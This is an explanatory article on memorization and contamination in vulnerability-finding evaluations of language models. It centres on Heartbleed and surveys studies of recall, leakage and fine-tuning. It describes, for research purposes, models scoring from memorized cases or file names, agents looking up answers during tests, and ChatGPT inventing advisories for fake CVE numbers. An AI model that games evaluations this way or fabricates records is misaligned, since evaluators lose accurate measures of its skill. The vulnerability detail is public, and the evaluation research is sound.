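# Memorization of famous CVEs and contamination in vulnerability-finding evaluations

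## What does it mean for a model to have seen a vulnerability before?

Vulnerability-finding evaluations test how well a large language model can find security flaws in software. To grade the model's answers, test builders need flaws that are already known, so most use flaws that were found, fixed and written about in public, often years before. Model developers gather the text and source code they train on from the same public web. A model may therefore be tested on a flaw it saw in training, and get the answer right by remembering the case instead of analysing the code.

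That worry rests on several assumptions, any of which may be false. *Exposure* means that a test case's code, fix, advisory or write-ups are in the training data. *Memorization* means that the model has stored that particular case and can recall it, which exposure makes possible but does not guarantee. *Recognition* means that the model identifies the code it is shown as the known case and answers from memory. *Contamination* is exposure that could raise a model's test score without improving its skill.

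Outsiders can seldom check whether a model was even exposed to a vulnerability during training. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, and noted that many developers no longer disclose the details of their training data. The review settled for rating leakage as "likely present" where test data had been online before the model's training cutoff. The cutoff is the date after which, by the developer's account, the training data contains little or nothing. Leakage of test data into training was one of five pitfalls that each appeared in more than a fifth of the papers.

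### CVE records, weakness classes, advisories and fixes

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a numbered public record of one known vulnerability in a particular product. The number lets people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. Software suppliers, open-source projects, researchers and national response teams assign the numbers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). Each record consists of the number, a brief description, and references to reports and advisories, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE Records*.

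Under the CVE rules, a test built from CVE records is built from published material. An organisation must reject a number it has assigned if nobody discloses the flaw publicly, and it should not assign numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available.

The MITRE Corporation maintains a catalogue of the types of mistake behind CVEs, called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a weakness as a general kind of mistake that may occur in many products, and a vulnerability as a specific case of it that an attacker can exploit in one product. The weakness in one CWE entry can therefore be the root cause of many CVEs. For example, CWE-125 is the out-of-bounds read, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of the data it was supposed to read.

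A CVE is usually accompanied by an advisory and a fix commit. In the advisory, the supplier tells users which versions are affected and what to do about them. The fix commit is the source code change that removes the flaw, along with the programmer's short message about it. Because the commit preserves the lines before and after the change, test builders can also use it to make a vulnerable-patched pair, which is two nearly identical pieces of code, one with the flaw and one without. They can then check whether a model tells the two apart.

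### The Heartbleed bug

Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) was a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used software library that implements TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. TLS has an optional "heartbeat" feature, in which one computer sends a short message and the other sends the same content back to show that the connection is still alive. A heartbeat request consists of one byte for the message type, two bytes for the length of the content, the content itself (called the payload), and at least 16 bytes of padding, in that order.

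OpenSSL's code read the length field from the request and never compared it with the number of bytes that had arrived. It reserved a reply buffer to fit the claimed length, then copied that many bytes into it, starting at the payload. Suppose an attacker sends the four-letter word "bird" and claims a length of 500. The code copies the word and the next 496 bytes of the server's memory. A two-byte length field can hold numbers up to 65,535, which is why OpenSSL (2014) warned in its advisory of a leak of up to 64k of memory. That memory could contain passwords and private encryption keys. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the failure as a chain in which the missing check leads to a wrong size in the call `memcpy(bp, pl, payload)`, then to a pointer beyond its bounds, and finally to the over-read.

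The fix is small. Its central line, visible in the copy that Google's offshoot of OpenSSL imported as BoringSSL's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, reads:

`if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length) return 0;`

Here `payload` is the claimed length and `rrec.length` is the number of bytes received. For the malicious "bird" request, the left side is 519 and the right side is 23, so the server silently drops the message. For a valid request with a claimed length of 4, both sides are 23 and the server replies. A second new line drops any message shorter than 19 bytes, the minimum length even with an empty payload. The programmers put both checks in two files, `t1_lib.c` and `d1_both.c`, because OpenSSL had one heartbeat function for ordinary TLS and a nearly identical one for DTLS, the variant for datagram traffic.

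### What the training data may hold

A model that "has seen Heartbleed" may have seen quite different things, and they are worth different amounts in a test.

| Material in the training data | In the case of Heartbleed | What recalling it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | The heartbeat functions in OpenSSL 1.0.1 to 1.0.1f | Familiarity with the code, but no verdict on it |
| Fixed code | The same functions in 1.0.1g | The missing lines, by comparison with the code under test |
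| Advisory or CVE record | OpenSSL's notice; the public database entries | Product, versions, component and type of flaw |
| Tutorials and write-ups | Line-by-line explanations, published exploits | A ready-made chain of reasoning, perhaps a working attack |
| Benchmark file | A row that pairs the function with the label "vulnerable" | The graded answer itself |

Seeing the vulnerable code alone helps a model least. The code entered OpenSSL's public repository at the end of 2011 and shipped in March 2012, more than two years before the flaw became public. Copies from that period don't indicate that anything is wrong, so a model can recall that the function is vulnerable only if it has also seen a later document that identifies the flaw.

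Those later documents vary a good deal in how much detail they give about the bug. OpenSSL's advisory is a few sentences long and names no file or function. The description in *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), names the two source files. NIST's specification identifies the function, the line numbers and the faulty copy operation. Someone who had read only the advisory would know that OpenSSL's heartbeat handling was unsafe but would still have to find the faulty code, while someone who had read NIST's specification could go straight to it.

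Even grading a model on a bug's class label can reward memory, because several labels may be defensible. NVD files Heartbleed under CWE-125. A copy of GitHub's advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-w8r8-w5w4-4w4v* (2022), repeats NVD's description word for word but also lists CWE-119. MITRE's data, reproduced in GCVE's *CWE-130*, describe the bug as a chain from CWE-130 (an inconsistent length parameter) to CWE-126 (a buffer over-read). A test that accepts only CWE-125 would credit a model that remembers the NVD entry but fail one that reasons its way to CWE-126.

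### Why fame matters

Few flaws have left as many traces as Heartbleed. The original fix, *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014), is dated late on 5 April. OpenSSL published the advisory on 7 April. That evening Hoger (2014) told a security mailing list about it in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, with links to the advisory, the commit and a dedicated website, heartbleed.com. By the next morning McNamara (2014) had copied the whole patch into the source tree of the office suite LibreOffice, in *CVE-2014-0160 heartbeat*. On 10 April the programmer mithrandi (2014) posted the patch again as a GitHub snippet, *Debian CVE-2014-0160 patch*. The phrase "A missing bounds check in the handling of the TLS heartbeat extension" recurs in the advisory, the commit message and many copies.

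Heartbleed was also described in many other places. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists notices from Fedora, FreeBSD, OpenBSD, Cisco and Juniper. The US government published a plain-language alert, CISA's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*. The CVE record, as displayed in CIRCL's *CVE-2014-0160 (GCVE-0-2014-0160)* (2014), has 129 references. In an April 2014 survey, 60 percent of American adults had heard of the bug. An obscure flaw in a small library may have only a single record that links to a commit, and no one may ever have explained it.

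A model has far more chances to memorize a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data than one that appears once. Developers commonly remove exact duplicates, which would reduce the number of copied patches but have less effect on the explanations, since each author worded them differently. Contamination is therefore unlikely to be even across a benchmark. A model may have memorized a lot about a few famous cases and almost nothing about the rest. Only experiments on models, not these counts, can show whether any model recognizes Heartbleed.

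### Recall, learned pattern and look-up

A model that correctly reports the Heartbleed flaw may be recalling it from published write-ups. If so, it connects the function name `tls1_process_heartbeat` with the famous bug and repeats what the write-ups say. It would give the same answer if the tester had deleted half the function, and that answer would not help predict how the model would do on a program nobody has written about.

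The model may instead have applied a learned rule that code must check a length sent over the network against the number of bytes received before using it in a copy. This is legitimate skill because the rule transfers to new code. Human specialists also learn it from old cases, and MITRE uses Heartbleed as an example for CWE-130 to teach it. Exposure to a famous bug is therefore not harmful in itself. Training on Heartbleed may make a model better at finding length errors everywhere, but it may also make the model's score on Heartbleed meaningless.

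The model may also have looked up the answer during the test. Many evaluations now run the model as an agent with a command line and sometimes a web connection. The agent can search for the function's name, read later commits in the repository's history, or open a change log that describes the flaw. Choosing a flaw disclosed after the training cutoff doesn't prevent this, because the advisory is online by the time of the test. The remedy is to cut the web connection and remove the repository's history, though this doesn't prevent recall from training. Sometimes the answer is in the test material itself. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) points to the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of more than 80,000 artificial test cases whose file names contain the number and name of the weakness. A model can copy the weakness class from the file name without having seen Juliet before or reading the code.

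Recalling a known vulnerability is not sharply distinct from recognising a general pattern. Much software includes copies of OpenSSL, and under the CVE rules, products that share the vulnerable code also share the CVE number. A model that finds Heartbleed in a lightly edited copy is doing something between remembering and generalising. One correct answer can't show how much it relied on each, so a tester has to change the code and check how the model's answer changes. If the model analyses the code, adding the missing bounds check should change its verdict, and renaming functions should not. A model that relies on recognition may instead keep its verdict after the fix and change it after the renaming.

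### Test formats and scores

The simplest test format is labelling, in which the model receives one function and answers whether it is vulnerable, sometimes with the CWE class. The model can answer from recall alone, since a vague association between "heartbeat" and "famous bug" is enough to produce a yes. Vulnerable-patched pairs make this harder. The fixed heartbeat function has the same name and nearly the same text as the flawed one, so a model that only recognizes the case will label both vulnerable. To get the pair right from memory, it must also remember what the fix changed.

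In a localisation test, the model receives a larger body of code, up to a whole repository, and has to name the flawed methods. Most of the work is searching for them. Korda and Evron's analysis tool extracted 15,232 functions from the OpenSSL repository, and a filter for code reachable from outside input reduced these to 390. A model that remembers the NVD description can skip nearly all of that search, because the description contains the file names. It might even answer correctly without opening the files. Since recall helps here by supplying the location, a precise memory helps much more than a vague one.

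The most demanding format requires a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers the vulnerability. The tester runs the input against the flawed program and, in stricter designs, against the fixed one too, where it should have no effect. An explanation without a working input gets no credit. Recall can still help in two ways. The model may reproduce a published exploit (the NVD entry for Heartbleed links to several), or it may remember where the flaw is and what sort of input reaches it, then work out the bytes itself. This partial recall helps more when the trigger is simple. Heartbleed needs only a small payload with a large claimed length, so a description of the flaw is nearly a description of the attack. A flaw that needs a malformed file with hundreds of bytes in the right places leaves the model much more to work out. A working PoC proves that the flaw is real and that the model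 can trigger it, but not that the model found it without recall.

Labelling and localisation tests usually report three numbers. Suppose a test has 100 functions, 10 of them flawed, and a model flags 12, of which 8 really are flawed. *Precision* is the share of reports that are right, 8 out of 12, or 0.67. *Recall* is the share of flaws found, 8 out of 10, or 0.80. (Beside precision and F1 the word has this technical sense, and nothing to do with memory.) *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

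F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A model therefore cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything in a set where flaws are rare.

Now suppose that the model made 3 of its 8 correct reports by recognizing famous cases, and would otherwise have missed them. Without that recognition, it would have flagged 9 functions, 5 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.56, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.53. Recognizing three cases in a test of a hundred functions therefore raised F1 by 0.20.

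F1 can overstate a model's ability even more in a balanced set. If a model recognizes every case in 100 vulnerable-patched pairs but cannot tell the vulnerable version from the patched one, and so flags all 200 functions, its recall is 1.00, its precision is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.67. The same model scores zero under a stricter metric that credits a pair only if the model classifies both functions correctly.

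## Do models recognize famous vulnerable code such as Heartbleed?

Heartbleed probably appears in training data often enough for large models to recognize it, but nobody seems to have published a controlled test. Such a test would give models the flawed heartbeat function, or the code behind another famous CVE, and compare their answers with those for similar code that nobody has written about. Researchers have instead tested models on artificial test cases, ordinary bugs with no security record, and CVE numbers without code.

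Practitioners' demonstrations don't fill the gap. In *Needles and haystacks*, the code-scanning company Semgrep recalls that many vendors rushed to announce "our tool can find Heartbleed, too!" once the bug was public. These claims are anecdotes, because the vendors already knew where the flaw was. Semgrep also objects that such a find means little without knowing how many false alarms came with it. Semgrep's own trial, on a flaw that Anthropic's model Mythos had found, gives some idea of how much knowing the answer helps. At first, none of the models found the flaw. They came closer when Semgrep narrowed the search to the function containing it, but still didn't find it reliably. Semgrep notes that models can find it reliably when given a precise description of how it works. For Heartbleed, a model could supply that description from memory.

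### Asking for the CVE

The most direct test is to show a model code with no other context and ask which CVE it belongs to. For Heartbleed, the function name `tls1_process_heartbeat` nearly reveals the answer, so a model trained on the news coverage but not the code could still get it right. A tester would have to remove names and comments, then add decoys, such as the patched function and some length-handling code that never had a CVE. Without decoys, a model that answers "Heartbleed" for anything resembling OpenSSL would get a perfect score.

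Lin and Mohaisen (2025), in *From Large to Mammoth*, come closest to testing this. They studied how well language models detect flaws in Java and C/C++ files, and also asked the models to connect flaws with CVE numbers or descriptions without access to a database. But they designed the study to measure detection. To prevent leakage, they reloaded the model before every prompt, which stops one answer from influencing the next but doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

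In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT with CVE numbers and no code. They drew 100 CVEs at random from GitHub's advisory database, gave ChatGPT each number and asked for the product, the weakness and a description. One evaluator compared the descriptions with the real advisories and judged 95 totally different, 3 quite different and 2 somewhat different. ChatGPT also wrote believable advisories for 97 of 100 made-up numbers, and it never pointed out that a number was fake.

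When they reversed the test and supplied the text of the real advisories, ChatGPT gave the right CVE number for 94 of 100. Some of those answers may have come from a web search, since the researchers used the ChatGPT product. Still, the contrast suggests that a model that fails with one cue may do much better with another. A CVE number differs from thousands of others by a digit or two, while an advisory contains product names, versions and technical details. The sample was random, and few of those 100 flaws can have had nearly as much coverage as Heartbleed.

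*LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) asked models about 500 CVEs but supplied the details of a different CVE with each question. The models often treated the wrong details as correct and based their answers on them, for both old and new CVEs. The paper concludes that models don't inherently distinguish individual CVEs. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because a model can be able to recall a CVE and still answer from the text in its prompt, as users usually want it to.

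### Continuing the code and measuring its predictability

Researchers can also test for memorization by giving a model the first part of a file and checking whether it continues the file word for word. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) used this method to extract 47 percent of its test samples from CodeGen-Mono-16B. The researchers chose samples that looked extractable, so the figure doesn't mean that the model had memorized half its training data. They also found that larger models memorized more.

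*Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models had memorized collections of real bugs that researchers use to evaluate automatic debugging. The most widely used collection, Defects4J, contains Java bugs and was first released in 2014. The researchers gave codegen-multi, a model with 6 billion parameters, the opening lines of a function from the corrected file for one of these bugs. The model reproduced the next twelve lines exactly, including the comment "assume 3 matches". This suggests memorization, because a programmer working independently might write the same logic but would be very unlikely to write the same comment.

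To go beyond single examples, they used two measures. The first, negative log-likelihood (NLL), measures how predictable a file is to a model. The model reads the file one token (a word fragment or symbol) at a time and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. For a file of N tokens:

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have an NLL of 0. On Defects4J, codegen-multi had an NLL of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.15, or 0.86, for each correct token. On Java projects from 2024, released after the model was trained, its NLL was 0.85 and the typical probability was 0.43.

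The second measure, n-gram accuracy, is closer to the continuation test. The researchers cut a file off at several points and count how often the model's next five tokens match the original exactly. Even on unfamiliar code, they match almost half the time because code is repetitive. A misplaced line break counts as a miss, so a high score is stronger evidence that the model memorized the file than a low score is that it didn't.

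| Model | NLL, Defects4J | NLL, new Java projects | 5-gram accuracy, Defects4J | 5-gram accuracy, new Java projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codegen-multi 6B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 82% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.90 | 64% | 50% |
| StarCoder 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 51% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 1.03 | 51% | 41% |

Models split text into tokens differently, so NLL values are comparable within a row but not between model families. Codegen-multi shows strong signs of memorization. Llama 3.1 shows weaker signs, and Ramos and colleagues point out that for the 70B version, Defects4J was only slightly more predictable than GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from 2023. The gap between Defects4J and the new projects is wider, but the new projects may contain less typical code. Defects4J also draws on prominent projects, and a corrected file usually differs from the flawed one by a few lines, so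 a model trained only on the flawed version would also give the corrected one a low NLL.

Training on code doesn't guarantee that a model memorizes it. StarCoder 2's developers trained it on The Stack, a public collection of source code that includes 80 percent of the Defects4J repositories, yet it did only a little better on Defects4J than on new code. Ramos and colleagues found that models trained on more text showed fewer signs of memorization, presumably because the benchmark made up a smaller share of their training data. Models with more parameters showed slightly more signs of it. Developers have since increased both training data and parameter counts, so these results from 2022–2024 models don't show how much current models have memorized.

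Familiarity with code also doesn't mean that a model can find the faults in it. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B to locate the faults in Defects4J, it scored nearly zero, though this was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions. For Heartbleed, a low NLL on the whole function would show that the model is very familiar with OpenSSL. A better test for memorization of the fix is the probability the model assigns to the exact bounds check that OpenSSL later added, at the spot where it was added. If that probability is high, and the model assigns a lower one to equally sensible checks in unfamiliar code, it has probably memorized the fix. This test requires token probabilities for text that the tester supplies, which developers of commercial models seldom provide. Evertz and colleagues ran a different memorization test, on commit messages, alongside the leakage experiment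 described below.

### File names and transcripts

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, looked for signs of memorization in newer models. They mainly studied whether language models can tell real alerts from false alarms in the output of static analysers, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat, both in a single prompt and as agents that could open files and run commands. Most of the cases came from the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small artificial Java programs, 1,415 of them vulnerable and the rest safe.

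To check whether the models had memorized this answer key, they gave each model only a case's name, such as BenchmarkTest00171, and asked whether it was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6 percent of the time, GPT-5 51.0 percent and DeepSeek Chat 49.8 percent. All three are at chance level, and answering "vulnerable" every time would also score 51.6 percent.

The result makes it unlikely that any of the models had memorized most of the answer key under those names, but a model could have memorized a small part. A model that knew 100 of the 2,740 labels and guessed the rest would be right about 51.8 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. As with CVE numbers, a model might also recognize a case by its code but not by its number.

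A file-name probe also does not detect what a model may have learned about the benchmark as a whole. Many of the benchmark's safe programs use the same tricks to look dangerous. In one program, user input would reach a database query only if (7×18) + 106 were 200 or less. The sum is 232, so the input never reaches the query. A model trained on many of these programs might learn to recognize such tricks and score better on all of them without having memorized any labels.

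This null result is weak evidence about famous CVEs. The OWASP programs are test cases with flaws planted by hand. They have no advisories or news coverage, and their names differ only in the digits. To remember them, a model would have to learn an arbitrary label for each of thousands of similar programs. Heartbleed, with its distinctive names and many write-ups, should be far easier to remember. A model that recognized only Heartbleed would produce the same result on the OWASP probe.

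Xiong and Zhang also searched 15,636 transcripts of OWASP runs for phrases such as "training data", "memorized" and "I've seen this before", and found no claim of earlier exposure. The search seems to have covered only cases in which the right answer was "safe", because 15,636 equals the 1,303 safe programs that the static analysers had wrongly flagged multiplied by the study's twelve combinations of model and set-up.

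A transcript that doesn't mention memorization is weak evidence against it, because a model can use something it has memorized without saying so. The three quoted phrases would also miss a model that wrote "this is the Heartbleed bug", which shows recognition without mentioning training. For real vulnerabilities, a tester would do better to search for CVE numbers, nicknames and details that are absent from the supplied code. Any matches would still need checking, since ChatGPT described nearly every invented CVE as though it existed.

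Their third check used code from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software with automatically generated inputs. They chose five C/C++ projects (mpv, libhevc, libical, gpsd and quickjs) with security fixes from January to March 2026, 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff. The static analyser CodeQL raised 804 eligible alerts on the versions just before the fixes. Two people labelled a random sample of 50 and concluded that 28 were real problems and 22 were false alarms.

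Claude Sonnet 4, running in the SWE-agent framework, identified 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real problem, for an F1 of 95.5 percent counting false alarms as the positive class. The same model identified only 8 of the 22 when given a single prompt. Since both set-ups used the same model, memory alone can't explain the difference. Xiong and Zhang then stopped the agent from opening other files, and its accuracy on all 50 alerts fell from 96 to 44 percent. It answered "unknown" on the 26 alerts it no longer classified correctly. An agent that remembered the answers would have depended less on those files.

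The agent was probably analysing the code for these alerts. The dates of the fixes are weak evidence of this, because much of the code in these projects is far older. A stronger safeguard is that the two raters wrote the labels themselves, so there were no published labels to memorize. But the test covered only one model and one agent on 50 alerts, and CodeQL had already flagged the locations. The result shows that the agent can do well without a remembered answer, but not how much memorization would improve its performance on a famous CVE.

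### Old answers to new inputs

A more telling probe changes the question so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) did this with ordinary programs in *When Names Disappear*. They gave models a program from one of two public test sets, ClassEval or LiveCodeBench, along with an input, and asked for the output. They used GPT-4o to generate new inputs for which the correct output differed from the published one. They dropped programs with only a few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a model could easily give the old output by chance. Then they counted how often a model gave the old output for the new input.

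GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick showed the effect most strongly on LiveCodeBench. Llama 4 Maverick repeated an old output 9 times. The count fell to 5 when the researchers replaced the names in the programs with near-identical strings of characters, and to 3 when they used misleading names. DeepSeek V3 repeated no old outputs on LiveCodeBench. It repeated 2 on ClassEval, and none after either kind of renaming. Le and colleagues infer that familiar names help a model retrieve a memorized answer.

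This is better evidence of recall than a high score, since a model that traced the program correctly would have given the new output. However, the counts are small. If the new input resembles the old one, a model could also overlook the difference and calculate the old output without recalling it. Renaming may change which mistakes a model makes for reasons unrelated to memory.

The experiment shows how recall can produce a specific wrong answer, but remembering an output such as "7" is different from remembering a security flaw. An equivalent test for Heartbleed would show the model the corrected function and see whether it still reports the missing check. The model could also make that mistake without recalling Heartbleed, simply by overlooking the new check, so the tester would need to know how often it overlooks checks in obscure functions.

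### Knowing the name and using it

A model that flags the Heartbleed function and, when asked, correctly names CVE-2014-0160 may have recognized the function first and reported the flaw from memory. Or it may have noticed the unchecked length, described it, and then matched the description to the famous case. The second route is plausible because ChatGPT gave 94 correct CVE numbers out of 100, which suggests that a good description can be enough to retrieve the CVE.

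If the tester asks for the CVE after the verdict, the model can infer it from its own explanation, but asking beforehand hints that the code is a known case. Using separate conversations avoids both problems but shows only that the model could have recognized the code, not that it did so when it gave its verdict. A model that can't name the CVE may still have relied on memory, since a vague association can be enough for it to answer "yes".

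Flaws that a model can name may also be easier to spot than those it can't, which complicates comparing the two groups. Suppose a model names the CVE for 20 of 100 flawed functions, and flags 18 of those 20 (90 percent) but only 40 of the other 80 (50 percent). Memory could explain the gap, but so could a difference in difficulty, since a famous flaw may be as simple as a single missing length check. Comparing each function with an altered copy of itself removes most of that difference.

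## How much do scores rise when test cases are put into the training data?

Researchers can also study contamination by training a model on test cases and measuring how far its score rises. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz and colleagues leaked a fifth of a vulnerability-detection test set into the training data, and F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11. On CWE-Trace, a benchmark of Linux kernel flaws from June 2026, models gained no measurable advantage from training on CVEs in the test. These results are compatible because the *Chasing Shadows* models trained on the exact functions in the test, with the correct labels, while the CWE-Trace models had often trained on different code that shared only a CVE number with the test case.

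### Leaking the test set on purpose

Both experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task after its general training (pretraining). Evertz and colleagues used three public collections of C/C++ functions, Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, which label each function as vulnerable or safe. They split each collection into 60 percent training, 20 percent validation and 20 percent test data, and fine-tuned CodeT5+, a code model with 220 million parameters, as a baseline. For each collection, they then fine-tuned five more models, adding 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the test functions to the training data.

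The paper plots F1 at each of these leakage levels but doesn't list the values. It reports that F1 is 0.08 to 0.11 above the baseline at 20 percent leakage and rises nearly linearly from there to 100 percent.

Simple recall would produce roughly this pattern. Suppose a model classifies a share *s* of the test correctly without leakage, and leakage of a share *d* makes it right on every leaked function but no better on the others. Then:

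gain = d × (1 − s)

With *s* at 0.60 and *d* at 0.20, the gain is 0.08, and it grows linearly with *d* until the model gets everything right. The formula matches the results from Evertz and colleagues only roughly, because it describes accuracy and they report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for vulnerable and safe functions. Macro-F1 can change faster than accuracy when flaws are rare.

Some of the gain could also come from having more training data. Leaking 20 percent of the test set enlarges the training set by about 7 percent, and leaking all of it does so by a third. Evertz and colleagues had no control group with the same number of fresh examples. They also scored each model on the full test set, so the results don't separate the leaked functions from the rest.

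Experiments outside security suggest that extra training data explains little of the rise in scores. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares how versions of Llama 2 score on original and paraphrased test questions, assuming that a model relying on recall does better on the original wording. Fine-tuning on the test set widened the gap between the two scores by 0.187 on average. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's legitimate training questions changed the gap by −0.012, indistinguishable from zero, though that group had only two models.

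*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that received roughly the same amount of training. The copy fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.47 percent on six benchmarks. The copy trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks averaged 53.27 percent. The contaminated copy still solved only 40 percent of the problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, even though it had trained on them three times.

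Leakage can raise a model's vulnerability-detection score even when the model never sees the flaw. CodeT5+ read at most 512 tokens of each function in this experiment, and 42 percent of the vulnerable functions in Devign, 52 percent in DiverseVul and 65 percent in PrimeVul are longer than that. Evertz and colleagues give the example of CVE-2014-2669, an integer overflow in PostgreSQL. The faulty multiplication starts at token 692, so a model that reads only the first 512 tokens cannot find it. A model that had been trained on the function with its label could still answer "vulnerable" from the opening lines.

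The leakage in this experiment was severe, because the models were trained for ten passes on the functions in the same format as in the test, with the label attached. Evertz and colleagues call the results of their case studies "illustrative lower bounds", but a model trained on the same function once or twice in pretraining, without a label, would presumably gain less. They ran each setting with a single random seed, so the spread between 0.08 and 0.11 may be partly noise.

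### The search for leakage in commercial models

Evertz and colleagues then looked for signs that existing models had memorized PrimeVul, whose functions come from well-known open-source projects. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three smaller open models. They gave each model a project's name, a commit's identifier and the first half of the commit message, and asked for the full message. They also gave each model the first half of a function and asked it to complete the function.

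No model reproduced any of the 100 messages or 100 functions. The researchers also found no near matches, which they defined as two texts with at least 75 percent of their distinct words in common. They concluded that leakage was unlikely for these models.

The evidence is weaker than that, because if a model could complete 3 percent of all the commit messages in PrimeVul, a random sample of 100 would still miss every one of them about 5 percent of the time. Those 3 percent could include the most famous cases. The test is also much stricter than a vulnerability test, which a model can pass by remembering one word, "vulnerable". *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) follows earlier work by Magar and Schwartz in distinguishing memorization, the ability to reproduce data seen in pretraining, from exploitation, the ability to classify that data correctly after fine-tuning.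 The commit-message test measures only memorization.

Chat models may also fail to output text they have memorized. To check this, Evertz and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 full commit messages, a technique meant to overcome this problem, but the model still reproduced none of the original messages. The paper does not specify whether the test messages were among the 1,000. If they were, the method failed to detect text the model had been trained on.

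The result of a memorization test can depend on the prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, when given a few examples from a benchmark, write out further test examples with their answers. Half a commit message may therefore be a poor cue. The benchmarks in that paper were not collections of vulnerabilities, so the finding doesn't show that any model has memorized PrimeVul.

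Evertz and colleagues also searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the repositories behind PrimeVul and found no matches. They searched only the snapshots listed in the 2020 GPT-3 paper, so the result doesn't show what developers collected for later models. A repository missing from Common Crawl could also still be in the training data, because developers have other sources of code. Evertz and colleagues note in their appendix that OpenAI trained Codex, an early code model, on 159 GB of code from GitHub.

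### Training on the same CVEs

CWE-Trace contains 834 samples, one vulnerable and one patched for each of 417 Linux kernel CVEs. The CVEs cover 74 weakness classes. Two reviewers inspected the samples by hand and kept the surrounding code needed to understand each flaw. About three quarters of the CVEs date from 2024 or earlier, and the rest from 2025.

For each CVE, a model has to say whether the flawed version is vulnerable and whether the patched version is. It then answers both questions again with a hint about the weakness class. The main score is the average accuracy over these four questions, so guessing gives 50 percent. A missing answer counts as wrong.

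The researchers tested eight models without further training. They also fine-tuned three base models (Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1) on each of five vulnerability datasets, which gave 15 fine-tuned versions. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

Of the older CVEs in the test, 18 percent also appear in the LineVul training dataset, 34 percent in PrimeVul and 55 percent in MegaVul. The researchers could therefore compare how much fine-tuning helped on these "seen" CVEs and on clean ones. If the models had memorized their training cases, they should have gained more on the seen CVEs.

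After training on LineVul, Qwen3-4B gained 33.2 points on seen CVEs and 36.0 on clean ones. DeepSeek-R1 got worse on both. Llama 3.1 barely changed on seen CVEs and got worse on clean ones. The researchers concluded that exposure gave no consistent advantage. That is a fair summary of the three models together, although Llama's result is in the direction you would expect from memorization.

Qwen3-4B's large gains came mainly from learning to give usable answers, and had little to do with finding flaws. Before fine-tuning, it gave a usable answer to only 36.9 percent of the questions about older CVEs. Afterwards, it answered more than 91 percent, but the version trained on LineVul scored 49.7 percent on the older CVEs, about what guessing would give. A jump of more than 30 points from answering more questions could easily hide a small gain from memorization.

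### Why a shared CVE number isn't exposure

The researchers explain the null result by pointing out that a CVE number can appear in both the training data and the test even when the same flawed function does not. Suppose a kernel fix adds a missing lock to one function and makes small changes to three others that call it. An automated dataset may list all four functions under the same CVE. If a model is trained on the three callers and tested on the function that lacked the lock, its training data includes the CVE but not the flawed code.

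This is common in the datasets they used. For every vulnerable function, the raw data held 51 others labelled safe under the same CVE number. In MegaVul, the CVE number often led to a different function in another part of the kernel. In LineVul, the researchers checked eight of the shared CVEs. The vulnerable function was always held back from training, so the models had trained only on safe functions from those fixes.

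The LineVul finding weakens the comparison of 33.2 and 36.0 points, which comes from the model trained on LineVul. If the other shared CVEs resemble the eight the researchers checked, the model was never trained on the flawed functions and had nothing useful to recall. In that case, the comparison can't show whether models benefit from memorized cases.

The researchers' weakness class also differed from the training label for 88 of the 281 training samples that shared a CVE with the test. Combining these with the 49 samples from LineVul, they estimate that 84 percent of the nominally contaminated samples carried no usable signal.

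The published numbers don't support that estimate. Even if the two groups had no samples in common, they would total 137 of 281, or 49 percent. The mismatched functions in MegaVul could raise the share, but the paper doesn't report how many there are. A wrong weakness class also matters less than the estimate implies, because a model trained on a flawed function labelled "vulnerable, CWE-416" could still recall that it was vulnerable, even if the right class was CWE-362.

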